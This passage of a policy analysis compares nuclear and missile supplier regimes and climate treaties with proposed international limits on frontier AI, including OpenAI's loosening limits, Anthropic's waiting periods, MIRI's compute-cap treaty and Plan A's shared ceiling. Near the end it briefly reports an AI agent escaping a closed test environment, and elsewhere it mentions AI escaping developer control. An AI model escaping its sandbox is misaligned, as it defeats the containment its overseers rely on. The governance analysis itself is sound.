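The proposal closest to the climate principle is the World Internet Conference's *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance for the Well-being* (2025), which had strong Chinese participation. It cites the principle and would assign duties by level of development and capacity. Yi Zeng and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh of Cambridge University led the work, and the contributors included people from Alibaba Cloud, Tencent and MiniMax. They want a system centred on the UN, and they argue that export controls leave countries less able and willing to cooperate on safety. Assigning duties by capacity would give China heavier duties than most of the countries it speaks for, so it would matter a great deal who measured capacity.

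*Cultural Rights and the Rights to Development in the Age of AI* (2025) reaches a similar position based on human rights law. It uses the Kyoto Protocol as an example of how the law can tie a state's duties to its capabilities.

Other proposals borrow the structure of climate treaties but put less emphasis on the division between rich and poor countries. In the *Framework Convention on Global AI Challenges*, Duncan Cass-Beggs and colleagues propose a general treaty with more specific protocols added later, as the Kyoto Protocol followed the climate convention. Duties would vary with the AI's risk, from no international rules for low-risk systems to licensing for riskier ones and tight conditions for the most dangerous. The NYU Center on International Cooperation's *Guidance for the New Global Dialogue on AI Governance 2026* suggests a framework with annexes that would link common tests of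 frontier models to shared computing power and a voluntary trust fund. In August 2026, Pearls and Irritations' *AI needs its own Paris Agreement* called for Paris-style commitments that countries update over time, but with limits and verification, because governments don't trust each other enough to rely on promises.

ICT4Peace (2026), a Swiss foundation, models its proposal for AI rules on bank regulation. After the 2008 financial crisis, governments agreed on common standards for banks whose failure would endanger the whole system and left the rest to national rules. ICT4Peace would make rules binding only for AI above a threshold of compute and capability, and would support developing countries in other ways. Most countries would be exempt in practice because they have no such systems, and nobody would have to decide whether China is a developing country.

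### When one exempt country is enough

Climate harm depends on total emissions, which is the main reason to doubt that the unequal duties in climate treaties would suit frontier AI. A treaty that exempts a country producing 0.1 per cent of emissions still covers the other 99.9 per cent, so the exemption barely changes the result. But a single AI model that could help someone make a biological weapon, or that escaped its developers' control, might cause a catastrophe wherever it came from. Exempting one capable laboratory could therefore undo most of what an AI treaty achieved.

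*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a proposal for a strict halt, would apply the same ban to every party, verify compliance by tracking chips, and act against countries that did not join.

Defenders of unequal duties can point out that few countries could build such a model soon, so lighter duties for the rest weaken the treaty little for now. But the cost of reaching a given level of AI falls each year, and distillation and open-weight models help newcomers. Chinese developers have also already rented restricted chips in Malaysia and Thailand, and a company that faced a limit at home could likewise rent chips in any exempt country.

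The better reply is to keep one ceiling on dangerous capabilities for all countries and make their other duties unequal. Rich countries could pay for inspections, poor countries could have longer to set up their regulators, and both groups could have equal votes over the money, as in the ozone fund. Some of AI's harms, including its electricity use, add up as emissions do, so exemptions for small users would be reasonable in those cases.

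A common ceiling on AI with unequally shared costs would suit Kenya better than China. Chinese developers are close enough to the frontier for a ceiling to restrict them, and China is too advanced to expect much compensation.

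## How long rules made by suppliers last: nuclear and missile technology

The climate and ozone treaties gave developing countries lighter duties, whereas governments that export nuclear and missile technology have restricted what such countries can buy. They do this through supplier regimes, which are groups of exporting states that agree among themselves what not to sell to others. Many of their customers have called these groups unjust since the 1970s, but the two main ones still operate. The American chip controls rest on a similar idea, so the older groups offer some evidence of how long openly unequal rules can last and what they achieve.

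### The promise in Article IV

The Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons, in force since 1970, lets the five members that had tested nuclear weapons before 1967 keep them: the United States, Russia, Britain, France and China. Every other member promises not to acquire them and accepts inspections, known as safeguards, by the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). In return, Article IV recognises an "inalienable right" of all members to use nuclear energy for peaceful purposes "without discrimination", and promises them the "fullest possible exchange" of equipment, materials and information. No treaty gives countries that are behind in AI a comparable claim to it.

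Governments disagree about the limits of this right. It has to conform with the treaty's bans on spreading and acquiring weapons, and the hardest case is uranium enrichment, which can produce either reactor fuel or material for a bomb. At a conference to review the treaty in May 2026, Britain denied that the treaty gives any "standalone right to uranium enrichment" (United Nations transcript, *Main Committee III*, 2026). Indonesia claimed a sovereign right to "the full national fuel cycle", which includes enrichment, on behalf of the treaty's members in the Non-Aligned Movement, a group of about 120 mostly developing countries (Non-Aligned Movement, *Statement by The Delegation of the Republic of Indonesia*, 2026).

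The movement also complained that "non inclusive and targeted export control regimes" still restrict sales to developing countries. Cameroon proposed that any measure limiting the right should have to be justified under the treaty and reviewed regularly. Canada and Norway replied that export controls help nuclear trade because sellers need to trust their buyers.

The Nuclear Suppliers Group is the main supplier regime for nuclear technology. In a history circulated by the IAEA, *Communication Received from the Permanent Mission of the Argentine Republic* (2026), the group defends itself by saying that suppliers have refused few treaty members anything on its lists, and that almost all refusals concerned countries with nuclear programmes outside safeguards. Outsiders can't easily check this because the group's meetings are confidential.

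China has belonged to the Nuclear Suppliers Group since 2004, but it makes the same complaint as countries that buy the technology. The Chinese Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Working Paper on the Elements of the Final Document* (2026) objects to countries that cite non-proliferation to justify ideological divisions and broken supply chains, or that "overstretch the concept of national security". Chinese officials use almost the same words about AI. Evidently a government can make this complaint and still help to run a supplier regime.

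### The London group

India exploded a nuclear device in May 1974 and called the test peaceful. The plutonium came from a reactor that Canada had supplied for civilian use, with heavy water from the United States (Hibbs 2024, *Will India and Pakistan Ever Join the Nuclear Suppliers Group?*). US Secretary of State Henry Kissinger then chose a "low visibility" meeting of the most advanced suppliers over a large public conference, according to documents from the Wilson Center, a Washington research institute. Canada, France, Japan, the Soviet Union, Britain, the United States and West Germany met in London in 1975.

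The Nuclear Suppliers Group published its guidelines in 1978. A supplier should sell listed items only if the buyer's government promised not to use them in nuclear explosives, accepted safeguards on them and protected them from theft. Suppliers should also show restraint in selling equipment for enrichment or for reprocessing, which extracts plutonium from used fuel. But the guidelines did not require "full-scope" safeguards, which cover all of a country's nuclear activities, so a country that bought an inspected reactor could still build others without inspection.

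Drawing on British archives, *Finally a functional regime* (Stewart, 2025) explains that the group left this gap because France, which had not joined the treaty and considered it discriminatory, refused to require full-scope safeguards. French officials also wanted to avoid a nuclear version of CoCom, the Western embargo on the Soviet bloc. After September 1977 the full group did not meet for almost fourteen years. The Carter administration had turned to reprocessing, and France argued that another meeting would revive developing countries' suspicion that the suppliers were conspiring against them. Like the containment charge in AI talks, this suspicion influenced negotiations that the people who held it did not attend.

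The pause helped Pakistan. By 1976 British officials knew that Pakistan was trying to buy inverters, electrical devices with many industrial uses. Some inverters can also power the centrifuges that enrich uranium, but inverters were not on the group's list. By the time Britain decided to control them in 1978, the group had stopped meeting, so Britain listed eleven other governments to approach separately. Pakistan had working centrifuges by 1978. In 1981 Britain took a proposal on centrifuge parts to a different committee of suppliers, one tied to the treaty, partly because that committee was "less open to criticism by the G77".

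The Nuclear Suppliers Group met again in 1991, mainly because Iraq's secret weapons programme had been discovered. The next year it added a list of dual-use goods, which have both nuclear and ordinary uses, and made full-scope safeguards a condition of new sales to states without recognised nuclear weapons. France joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty that year. The suppliers had written the full-scope condition alone, but in 1995 the treaty's members, most of them customers rather than suppliers, endorsed it, which made it harder to describe as only the suppliers' rule.

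The group now has 48 members and decides by consensus. Its guidelines aren't legally binding, and each government issues its own licences.

### An exemption for India

The 1992 rule shut India out of most nuclear trade because India had stayed outside the treaty and kept some of its facilities uninspected. In 2005 the United States, which wanted India as a counterweight to China, began working towards a nuclear deal with it. In September 2008, under American pressure, the suppliers exempted India from the rule. Members could sell it listed items for civilian facilities under safeguards, according to NonPro Archive's *India NSG Exemption* (2008). India in turn promised to separate its civilian and military facilities, follow the suppliers' guidelines and continue its moratorium on nuclear tests.

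The exemption gave India much of what other countries had obtained by giving up nuclear weapons. This explains why the Non-Aligned Movement, which criticizes export controls, also demands in its statement a "total and complete prohibition" on nuclear sales to states that are outside both the treaty and the safeguards system. Developing countries that kept their side of the bargain are asking the suppliers to be stricter.

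India denounced the Nuclear Suppliers Group as an unjust cartel for three decades, but in 2016 it applied to join. Pakistan applied too, with Chinese encouragement, according to Hibbs. China insisted on common criteria for all states outside the Non-Proliferation Treaty, and by some accounts it alone blocked India's entry. World Nuclear News' *No decision on India's NSG membership* (2016) reports that the members agreed only to keep discussing such states. India TV's *India must sign Non-Proliferation Treaty to gain entry into Nuclear Suppliers Group* reports that China has also told India to sign the treaty first. Yet China still sells reactors to Pakistan, which hasn't signed either, and says it agreed to all these sales before the 1992 rule. India Gazette's *Slovakia reaffirms constructive approach for India Nuclear Suppliers Group membership* shows that India was still collecting promises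 of support in 2026.

The Nuclear Suppliers Group decides by consensus, which keeps India out but also protects its exemption, because every member would have to agree to withdraw it. A similar rule in an AI agreement would prevent Washington from changing the terms on its own, as Beijing fears it would. India has benefited less from the exemption than it hoped. It planned twelve reactors with American and French companies, but none had been built by late 2024, largely because of India's rules on who pays for an accident.

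### The missile regime

The Missile Technology Control Regime (MTCR) began with talks among five Western governments in 1983. Canada and Japan joined them, and the seven announced the regime on 16 April 1987, according to the Nuclear Threat Initiative, an American non-profit. The regime is not based on a treaty and describes itself as an "informal political understanding". It has no equivalent of Article IV of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, so it gives no country a right to rocket technology for peaceful use.

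Its main threshold covers rockets and drones that can carry 500 kilograms at least 300 kilometres. A simple nuclear warhead weighs roughly 500 kilograms. These systems and their main components form Category I, which members should hardly ever export. Category II covers less sensitive items, which members judge case by case. A rocket flies further with a lighter load, so members have to consider how far it could carry 500 kilograms, as well as the range and payload the seller advertises. The threshold also covers satellite launchers, which use much the same technology as long-range missiles.

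Whether China's M-11 missile fell within the limit depended on how its range was measured. It could carry about 800 kilograms for slightly less than 300 kilometres, so Chinese officials said it was within the limit. American officials replied that it would exceed the limit with a lighter warhead. On 27 May 1991 President George H. W. Bush imposed sanctions on China for selling M-11 parts and technology to Pakistan, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Missile Technology Control Regime (MTCR) Chronology*. China agreed in 1992 to follow the guidelines without becoming a member, according to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's *Missile Technology Control Regime MTCR Factsheet* (2017), and the United States lifted the sanctions. It imposed sanctions again in 1993 over further sales and lifted them in 1994 after China accepted the American way of measuring range.

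China published its own missile export list in 2002 and applied to join the Missile Technology Control Regime in 2004. The United States doubted that Beijing controlled its companies' sales, and the regime, which admits members by consensus, did not admit China. China had accepted most of the obligations without getting a vote on the rules. India, which the United States had also penalised over rocket technology, joined in 2016. Soon afterwards it agreed with Russia to produce a longer-range cruise missile, which annoyed Western members that had supported its entry.

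The United States has loosened the rules when they cost it sales. In July 2020 it began treating some large drones that fly slower than 800 kilometres an hour as Category II, partly to sell more of them, according to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's *MTCR Fact Sheet* (2020). China, which is not a member of the regime, was already selling armed drones to Middle Eastern countries that Washington had turned down. In January 2025 the Biden administration allowed more missile exports to close partners, and that September the Trump administration decided to review large drones as if they were crewed aircraft. American officials reasoned similarly when they let Nvidia sell China weaker chips instead of leaving the market to Huawei.

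### Which programmes stopped

The Missile Technology Control Regime has a mixed record, though the Arms Control Association's *The Missile Technology Control Regime at a Glance* reports that it has been credited with slowing or stopping several missile programmes.

| Programme | Main obstacle | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Argentina's Condor II missile | Loss of European suppliers, American pressure | Cancelled in the early 1990s |
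| Brazil's VLS satellite launcher | Shortage of foreign parts and of money | Never reached orbit; abandoned in 2016 |
| India's rockets and missiles | Loss of Russian engine technology | Its own engine flew successfully in 2014 |
| North Korea's missiles | Controls and sanctions | Intercontinental missile tested in 2017 |
| Iran's missiles | Controls and sanctions | Large arsenal; satellite in orbit in 2009 |

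Argentina was developing the Condor II missile with money from Egypt and Iraq and engineering from German and Italian companies, so it was vulnerable when those suppliers withdrew. It also had other reasons to give up the missile, since it had returned to civilian rule, was short of money and wanted better relations with Washington. It joined the Missile Technology Control Regime in 1993. Brazil joined in 1995 and kept working on its satellite launcher. Two launches failed in the 1990s, and in 2003 a third rocket exploded on the ground and killed 21 people. Export controls had slowed the work, although small budgets and technical mistakes probably hurt it as much. Brazil's case comes closest to the complaint that export controls hold back development, because its rocket was meant to launch satellites.

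A determined country with good engineers can eventually build what suppliers refuse to sell it, as India did. In 1993, under American pressure, Russia withdrew a promise to teach India how to make a rocket engine that burns very cold liquid fuel, and sold it a few finished engines instead. India needed about two decades to make its own. The controls had little effect on its military missiles, which use different engines, and in 2012 it tested a missile with a range of about 5,000 kilometres. North Korea, which the regime was meant to restrain, copied Soviet missiles that it had obtained from Egypt, then ignored the regime and sold missiles and expertise to Iran and Pakistan.

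Dinshaw Mistry's *Containing Missile Proliferation* (2003) concludes that controls worked best in combination with political pressure and could delay, but not stop, states that badly wanted missiles. Eliza Gheorghe argued in 2019 that nuclear weapons spread more easily when suppliers compete for customers than when they act together. But R. Scott Kemp's 2014 study of centrifuges found that small teams with modest tools had often built them with little foreign help, which limits what export controls can do. All of these studies have trouble isolating the effect of controls, which usually coincided with alliances, sanctions and changes of government, so nobody can say how many countries would have the bomb without the Nuclear Suppliers Group.

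### Would a chip regime last as long?

Both regimes have lasted partly because few countries could make the controlled goods. The chip industry is even more concentrated. One Dutch company, ASML, makes the machines that print the finest patterns on chips, a Taiwanese company makes most advanced AI processors, and three companies make almost all the high-bandwidth memory. Only a few governments therefore have to cooperate, and the United States can pressure them because their companies use American technology. France's long refusal shows that a single reluctant supplier can obstruct such rules, but neither the Netherlands nor South Korea is as independent of the United States as France was.

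Finished models have many more suppliers, and China is one of the most important, so a supplier regime for open-weight models would achieve little without it. Models are also easier to copy than nuclear technology was. The engineer Abdul Qadeer Khan took centrifuge designs from Europe to Pakistan in the 1970s, but Pakistan then had to search the world for parts. Someone who downloads a model's weights needs only enough chips to run it. Chip controls can therefore slow the training of new models far more than the spread of existing ones.

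A supplier regime also depends on its targets being slow to make their own substitutes. After four years of American controls, Chinese chipmakers still produce far less than Nvidia, so AI chips have so far been more like India's rocket engine than Pakistan's centrifuges. But China has much more money and industry than India had in 1993. Reuters reported in December 2025 that Chinese engineers had built a prototype of the kind of machine only ASML sells, though it had not yet made working chips. If China could produce such machines in quantity, it could supply other countries as well as itself, and the American controls would be much less effective.

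Even a control that lasts may not produce a lasting lead. Chinese developers are years behind in chipmaking but only months behind in models. A delay of several years kept Argentina from acquiring missiles until its politics had changed. In AI, a few months may help a leader that uses them for safety work, but are probably too short for the trailing state to lose interest.

The nuclear group also gained support by admitting countries it had once tried to restrain. Under military governments, Argentina and Brazil ran nuclear programmes outside full safeguards, and South Africa built six bombs before dismantling them. All three joined between 1994 and 1996 and have provided every chair since 2022, according to *Statement by Ambassador Francisco Tropepi* (Tropepi, 2026). This makes it harder to portray the group as a club of rich Western countries. India's entry into Pax Silica, the American-led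 group on AI supply chains, looks like a similar step.

These countries could join because they had accepted a condition that almost any country could accept. A state without nuclear weapons that puts all its nuclear activities under safeguards can buy a reactor, whatever its political system. Under the chip controls, Chinese companies have no comparable way to qualify for the best American chips. The H200 rule of January 2026, which included checks on buyers, came closest, but it covered an older product and limited the quantity. Buyers who cannot qualify however well they behave have a strong reason to build substitutes.

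Admitting China to a chip regime would also be harder than admitting it to the Nuclear Suppliers Group, because the chip controls are aimed at China itself. When China joined the group in 2004, it already had nuclear weapons and the rules were aimed at other countries. Joining a chip regime would make sense for China only if Washington stopped trying to keep it behind and the two countries instead restricted dangerous AI exports to others. China's draft controls on its own most capable models suggest that it might be interested. Under such an arrangement, countries such as Brazil and Indonesia would face a cartel of the two leading suppliers, without a promise of access like the one in Article IV.

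## Designs meant to answer the objection: leader-first and equal limits

A supplier regime that admitted China would settle only who may buy AI technology. Limits on building frontier AI also require deciding who has to stop, and when. Under leader-first restraint, the state or company that is ahead stops or slows before the others must. Symmetric restraint applies the same rule to every party. An immediate freeze is symmetric, but it would keep every country in its current position, which trailing states fear.

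### Three deals in one model

A simple model shows how each design divides the cost. Suppose the leader's AI is at level 100 today and the follower's is at 60. Each side values its own level, plus half its lead over the other (a negative number for the side that is behind), minus the chance of a catastrophe times D, the harm the catastrophe would do to it:

*payoff = own level + ½ × (own level − rival's level) − chance of catastrophe × D*

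D is in the same units as the levels, so a D of 200 would cancel the value of having AI at level 200. The numbers are invented, and only the comparisons between them matter.

If the two sides race, the leader ends at 200 and the follower at 180, with a 20 per cent chance of catastrophe. The leader's payoff is 200 + 10 − 0.2D and the follower's is 180 − 10 − 0.2D. If they freeze immediately, they stay at 100 and 60, and the risk falls to 5 per cent. The follower then gets 60 − 20 − 0.05D, so it prefers the freeze when 40 − 0.05D is greater than 170 − 0.2D, which requires D to exceed about 867. The same calculation gives a threshold of 600 for the leader.

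In a leader-first deal, the leader waits at 100 until the follower arrives, and both stop there. Under a common ceiling, both continue to 150, where the risk is 8 per cent because the systems are more powerful.

| Outcome | Leader's payoff | Follower's payoff | Leader prefers it to a race if D exceeds | Follower prefers it to a race if D exceeds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Race | 210 − 0.2D | 170 − 0.2D | | |
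| Immediate freeze | 120 − 0.05D | 40 − 0.05D | 600 | 867 |
| Leader waits | 100 − 0.05D | 100 − 0.05D | 733 | 467 |
| Common ceiling | 150 − 0.08D | 150 − 0.08D | 500 | 167 |

Both sides must agree to a deal, so whether they reach one depends on the higher threshold in each row. For the freeze, that is the follower's 867, so a follower that took the danger as seriously as the leader, and suspected nobody's motives, could still refuse a freeze that the leader wanted. With waiting, the leader's threshold rises to 733 and becomes the higher of the two. The common ceiling requires the least fear of catastrophe because both sides keep more of their growth.

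The two sides could still disagree about where to set the ceiling. The leader does better under an immediate freeze than under the ceiling of 150 once D passes 1,000, but the follower does so only once D passes about 3,667. A leader that was sincerely frightened would therefore propose an immediate freeze, the deal that looks most like containment.

### What moves the numbers

The thresholds depend heavily on how much each side cares about being ahead. If each valued a lead at twice its size instead of half, the leader would accept a freeze at 400 and the follower only at 1,067. The follower would accept the ceiling even if there were no danger, since it would end level with its rival, but the leader's threshold for accepting it would rise to 750.

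Expectations about the race matter as much. The model assumes that the follower nearly catches up. If the race ended at 200 and 120, the follower would accept a freeze once D reached 267 and the ceiling at any D, while the leader would need a D of 800 for the freeze and 750 for the ceiling. American models pulled further ahead in late 2026. If both governments expect that to continue, China should become more willing to make a deal and the United States less willing.

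A ceiling is also equal only if the follower can reach it. Suppose chip controls hold the follower at 110 while the leader builds up to 150. The same written rule then becomes a much better deal for the leader, whose threshold falls from 500 to 333 while the follower's rises from 167 to 667.

These payoffs assume that neither side cheats. If the leader stopped at 100 and the follower secretly continued to 180, returning the risk to 20 per cent, the follower would gain by cheating whenever D was below 800. With D at 750, both would sign the leader-first deal, but the follower would break it if it could escape detection. Under the common ceiling, the leader would also gain by secretly continuing to 200 if D was below 625.

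The model also leaves out delay. It compares only end points, so it treats a wait of seven months the same as one of ten years, although the difference would be large for patients waiting for a new medicine. A third developer that stayed outside could keep the risk near 20 per cent, and the other two would then give up growth for nothing. Countries without a frontier developer don't appear in the model either. They would face less danger without stopping any work of their own, but they might lose some of the benefit of using better AI models.

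### Proposals at the end of 2026

OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, which Sam Altman and Greg Brockman published on 30 November 2026, asks developers to accept limits that loosen over time. On the same day Dario Amodei of Anthropic published a second essay on pacing, which proposes waiting periods between new models. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) has drafted a treaty with a low cap on training compute. The AI Futures Project's *Plan A*, a scenario from a group of forecasters, describes a ceiling that the United States and China raise together. Any of these could also include a share of the benefits for other countries and chips in return for inspections.

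| Proposal | Who stops first | What the follower gains | How others check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Limits that loosen | Whoever reaches the limit first | Time to catch up | Test scores; no checker named |
| Waiting periods | American companies | A few weeks | Evaluators inside each company |
| Treaty with a compute cap | Everyone at once | An end to American advances | Chip tracking and inspectors |
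| Shared moving ceiling | Everyone at once | A tie, and published research | Data centres that both sides audit |
| Chip relief for verification | Each side by turns | Computing power | Inspectors, before each delivery |
| Benefit-sharing | Donors give first | Data centres, access, money | Recipients can see what arrives |

### Limits that loosen, and Anthropic's response

Altman and Brockman want "evolving limits on how smart superintelligence becomes relative to people", and would require developers to demonstrate safeguards before passing each threshold. No company would have to volunteer to restrain itself first, but the leader would reach each limit first and have to stop while its rivals continue to advance towards it. Their proposal corresponds to the common ceiling in the model, which answers much of the containment objection.

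The answer depends on how the limit is raised. If each company could use its own evidence to qualify for a higher limit, the one with the most chips and safety researchers would probably qualify first and regain its lead at every step. If the limit rose for everyone at once, or companies shared the safety methods that justified raising it, a follower that had caught up would not fall behind again. OpenAI's two principles are compatible with either approach. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, notes that the company doesn't specify the first limit, who would check compliance or what would happen to a violator. Downes (2026), in *People must remain in control of the future*, a short commentary that shares its title with OpenAI's post, calls the proposal a fancy way of saying there are no limits, which is a fair criticism as long as nobody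 has put a number on the limit.

OpenAI's suggested measure is perplexity, a score for how well a model predicts text after pretraining, the first and broadest stage of training, with lower scores being better. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, expects "further transformative capabilities" when the logarithm of the score falls to about 0.68 to 0.70. He proposed that developers commit to not crossing a first limit until they reach a concrete milestone in monitoring AI behaviour.

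Scores from different companies are hard to compare because their models split text into pieces, called tokens, of different sizes, and smaller tokens are easier to predict. Davidmanheim (2026), in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but...*, points out that Anthropic uses many more tokens per word than OpenAI, so a simple comparison would make Anthropic's models look closer to any fixed limit than they are. Chinese developers would have the same problem, and would also want a say in the texts and languages the test used. Testers could correct for token size by scoring whole passages, but only if companies let them test unreleased models.

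Perplexity also does not measure what developers do after pretraining. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, notes that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 had similar scores in OpenAI's own figures, though they were released almost three years apart. A limit set in 2023 just beyond GPT-4's score would have allowed nearly all of OpenAI's progress up to late 2025. Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve*, estimates that open-weight models with the same perplexity improved 52 per cent as fast as the best open-weight models overall (likely range 35 to 75 per cent). If closed models behave the same way, which Ivanov is not sure they do, a perplexity cap could at most halve the speed of progress. Under such a cap, American companies could use their extra chips for later stages of training and widen their lead there.

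Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, makes a similar objection in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). In it, he released Anthropic's scores on 4 December and offered to work on shared measures, but argued that a limit based on perplexity would be easy to game and would push developers towards reinforcement learning, the later stage in which a model learns by trial and reward. Two leading companies have now published figures they used to keep secret. That gives a Chinese developer some idea of where a limit might fall, though neither has agreed to one.

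The proposal in Amodei's second essay is the closest thing to leader-first restraint that a leading company has adopted. Amodei would start with a waiting period of 60 to 90 days, during which a developer could not use a much more capable new model to improve later ones. Anthropic will try 14 days on its own. In *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, Lifland (2026) estimates that 60 to 90 days would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months, and 14 days by about two weeks. A six-week delay to a pretraining run would delay dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, because the rest of the company's research would continue.

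A Chinese developer that is months behind gains little from a two-week delay. Amodei also supports the MATCH, AI Overwatch and Chip Security bills in Congress, which would tighten chip controls (Mowshowitz, 2026, *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*). Under this model, the leader would pause briefly while holding the follower further back. That does not answer the containment objection, however useful the waiting period may be for safety.

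### A compute cap and a moving ceiling

MIRI's treaty draft, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, would ban training runs above 10²⁴ operations and require approval and monitoring for runs between 10²² and 10²⁴. Any group of chips more powerful than 16 H100s, which cost about $500,000 in 2025, would have to be in a monitored facility. Inspectors would at first have continuous physical access to the chips, because nobody can yet reliably verify from a distance how chips are being used.

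Such a cap would affect far more than the leading companies. Training DeepSeek's R1 took about four times as many operations as the draft allows. If each of the 38,231 GPUs in India's shared pool matched an H100, which is a generous assumption, the pool could reach the limit in about 18 hours. Governments that would barely be affected by a cap set near the frontier would have to put their national computing programmes under inspection.

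The plan would also restrict research, its most intrusive measure. It cites an estimate that better methods cut the computation needed for a given ability by a factor of three each year. After three years, a training run of 10²⁴ operations could match one that takes 2.7 × 10²⁵ with today's methods, slightly more than GPT-4's total. To keep the cap effective, inspectors would interview researchers and check that permitted training runs used only approved methods.

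In the model this is close to an immediate freeze, since companies could keep using the systems they already have. The drafters admit that their agreement "cedes the U.S. technological lead in AI". American companies would keep the better existing models for a while, but could no longer use their extra chips to build still better ones. China would also sit beside the United States on the council that runs the agreement, and the export controls would mainly target countries that refuse to join. For China, these terms weaken the objection considerably but don't remove it, because the United States would still have an advantage in chips for running models.

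Other countries would do worse than China. The draft gives the two powers control of the council, on the grounds that fewer members can act faster, and adds others only "as appropriate". It would attract reluctant countries with security and access to AI infrastructure for permitted uses, and pressure the rest with sanctions. A government that asks for an equal voice would probably see this as the exclusive club it complains about, with China now a member.

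*Plan A* comes closer to the common ceiling. In the scenario, the United States and China make a deal in 2029 to spread development over perhaps a decade instead of a single year. Axios' *First look* (2026) reported this aim when the plan appeared in July. Companies still build and sell AI, but under a ceiling that both countries raise at the same rate and time. The countries pause in the mid-2030s, when AI reaches the level of the most gifted humans. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026), whose author wrote some of the plan, argues that China would agree partly because it is losing the race, so "an enforced tie would be in their favor".

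The two countries would first take joint control of the supply of new chips, then find the existing ones, and finally move nearly all of them to data centres that each side can audit. The plan's forecasters think they could trace 98.5 per cent of existing chips through customer records and large data centres' electricity use. They estimate that a secret project on the remaining 1.5 per cent would need more than ten years to become decisive. Rodriguez and Cox report that the first monitoring equipment would cost less than $10 billion, and that monitoring would add perhaps 0.1 to 1 per cent to the cost of each new data centre. The equipment doesn't exist yet, but according to Astral Codex Ten it could be ready in one or two years.

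All AI research would also become public, so that dozens of companies around the world could catch up. This gives the follower more than any other proposal does, because published methods would help a developer reach the level that a ceiling only permits. It would almost completely answer China's containment objection. But American companies would have to give away knowledge that underlies much of their market value, and the model's figure of 500 for the leader does not include that loss.

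### Chips in return for inspections

Washington has still not offered to relax its chip controls in return for verified limits. After the Shenzhen summit, Trump said that he and Xi had agreed to do "some joint guardrails" (jacquesthibs, 2026, *Trump on superintelligence*), but he attached no terms about chips. An offer to lift existing controls would rely on the same incentive as the trade threat Salib proposes, and would be easier for Beijing to accept in public.

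The model suggests why Washington might want to give up the controls. With them in place, the follower rejects a ceiling of 150 unless D is above 667. Without them, the leader needs a D of only 500 and the follower 167, so both would sign at 600. At that level of harm, the leader's payoff is 90 in a race and 102 under the ceiling, so it would be better off giving up the controls to get the deal.

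The main difficulty is the order of the exchange. Washington would want inspections first, because China can expel inspectors in a day but the United States can't recall chips it has delivered. Beijing would fear showing its data centres to American inspectors and then getting nothing. The two could exchange in small instalments, with each delivery going to a data centre that both sides monitor. Washington could also let Chinese companies rent more computing power abroad than its November 2026 rule allows. It could cut off rented chips quickly if China broke the deal, which would lower the American risk but make the chips less valuable to China than chips of its own.

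Some of the verification tools might come from the export controls themselves. The Chip Security bill, as introduced in 2025, would require a way to verify where exported chips are. Washington wants this to catch smugglers, but both governments could use the same technology to confirm that declared chips had stayed in declared buildings. Trading inspections for relief from the chip controls would meet the containment objection if relief followed automatically from a passed inspection. If an American official could withhold relief for other reasons, Beijing would have opened its data centres with no guarantee of getting anything in return.

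### A share for countries that build no frontier models

Under *Plan A*, other countries would accept the rules in return for data centres on their territory, access to the AI and a share of the wealth it later creates. They would be observers with little voting power. Astral Codex Ten calls this "a nice gesture" that isn't strictly necessary, because no other country, acting alone, could do much with AI. This slightly underestimates their bargaining power, since both powers would need countries that rent out chips, such as Malaysia and Thailand, to admit inspectors.

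RAND, a research organisation that advises the US government, also recommends that the United States invest in sharing AI's benefits and in technology to verify possible agreements, according to Clark (2026) in *Import AI 473*. But RAND calls its strategy "Freedom of Action" and wants Washington to keep its options open. A country deciding whether to give up some of its own freedom would want a commitment that Washington could not easily drop.

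When donors deliver therefore matters more than what they promise. A government can see whether a data centre has arrived, but a share of future wealth depends on profits that don't exist yet and on companies that may not pay. Delivering before governments sign would meet their demand for access, but not their demand for a say in the rules. Giving them votes over a common fund, as the ozone treaty does, would partly meet that second demand, but the two powers that set the ceiling would still control it.

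### Why should the leader go first?

*How China Thinks About AI* (Thompson, 2026) sets out a common form of the American objection to going first, which is that America should slow down but can't unless China does, and China won't. In the model, a leader that stopped at 100 while the follower raced on to 180 would get 60 − 0.2D, compared with 210 − 0.2D in a race. It would give up 150 without reducing the danger. MIRI's drafters, who want a halt, agree that an American pause alone might gain only about six months before a Chinese company caught up.

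The best reply is that the leader can pause first and resume if its rival doesn't follow. Lifland proposes that the United States pause AI research as soon as possible, to gain time and show China that it is serious, and then try very hard to negotiate. If China kept racing whatever Washington offered, American companies would resume, going only as fast as they needed to stay ahead. The leader would therefore lose, at most, roughly its head start.

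In the model, whether that gamble is worthwhile depends on the chance of a deal. Suppose that D is 1,000 and the leader waits at 100 until the follower arrives. If they make a deal, the leader gets 50, compared with 10 from racing without a pause. If the follower refuses and the two race from equal positions to 190 each, the leader gets −10. Waiting therefore gains the leader 40 or loses it 20, so it is worthwhile if the chance of a deal is better than one in three. If the failed pause let the follower finish ahead, at 200 to the leader's 180, the loss would double and the chance would have to be better than even. If D were 2,000 and the two were in equal positions after a failed pause, a one-in-ten chance would be enough.

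People who dismiss the gamble have to be fairly sure that China would refuse, but Thompson found that many who build their case on China's intentions begin by admitting they are not experts on China. The evidence is mixed. In mid-November *Qiushi*, the Communist Party's theory journal, warned that AI could develop goals of its own and threaten human survival, but it didn't call for a slowdown, as jacquesthibs notes. The short pauses so far don't show whether China would refuse. OpenAI reports that in September it stopped training and testing its most capable models, "at a real competitive cost", because an AI agent had escaped from a closed test environment. It is not known to have asked any Chinese company to do the same.

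A pause meant as a signal would have to be long enough for Beijing to notice, expensive enough for Beijing to believe, and accompanied by an offer. If Washington tightened chip controls at the same time, the pause would cost American companies just as much, but Chinese officials could take it as a sign that Washington was confident the controls would protect the American lead.

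## Will China's position change as it nears the frontier?

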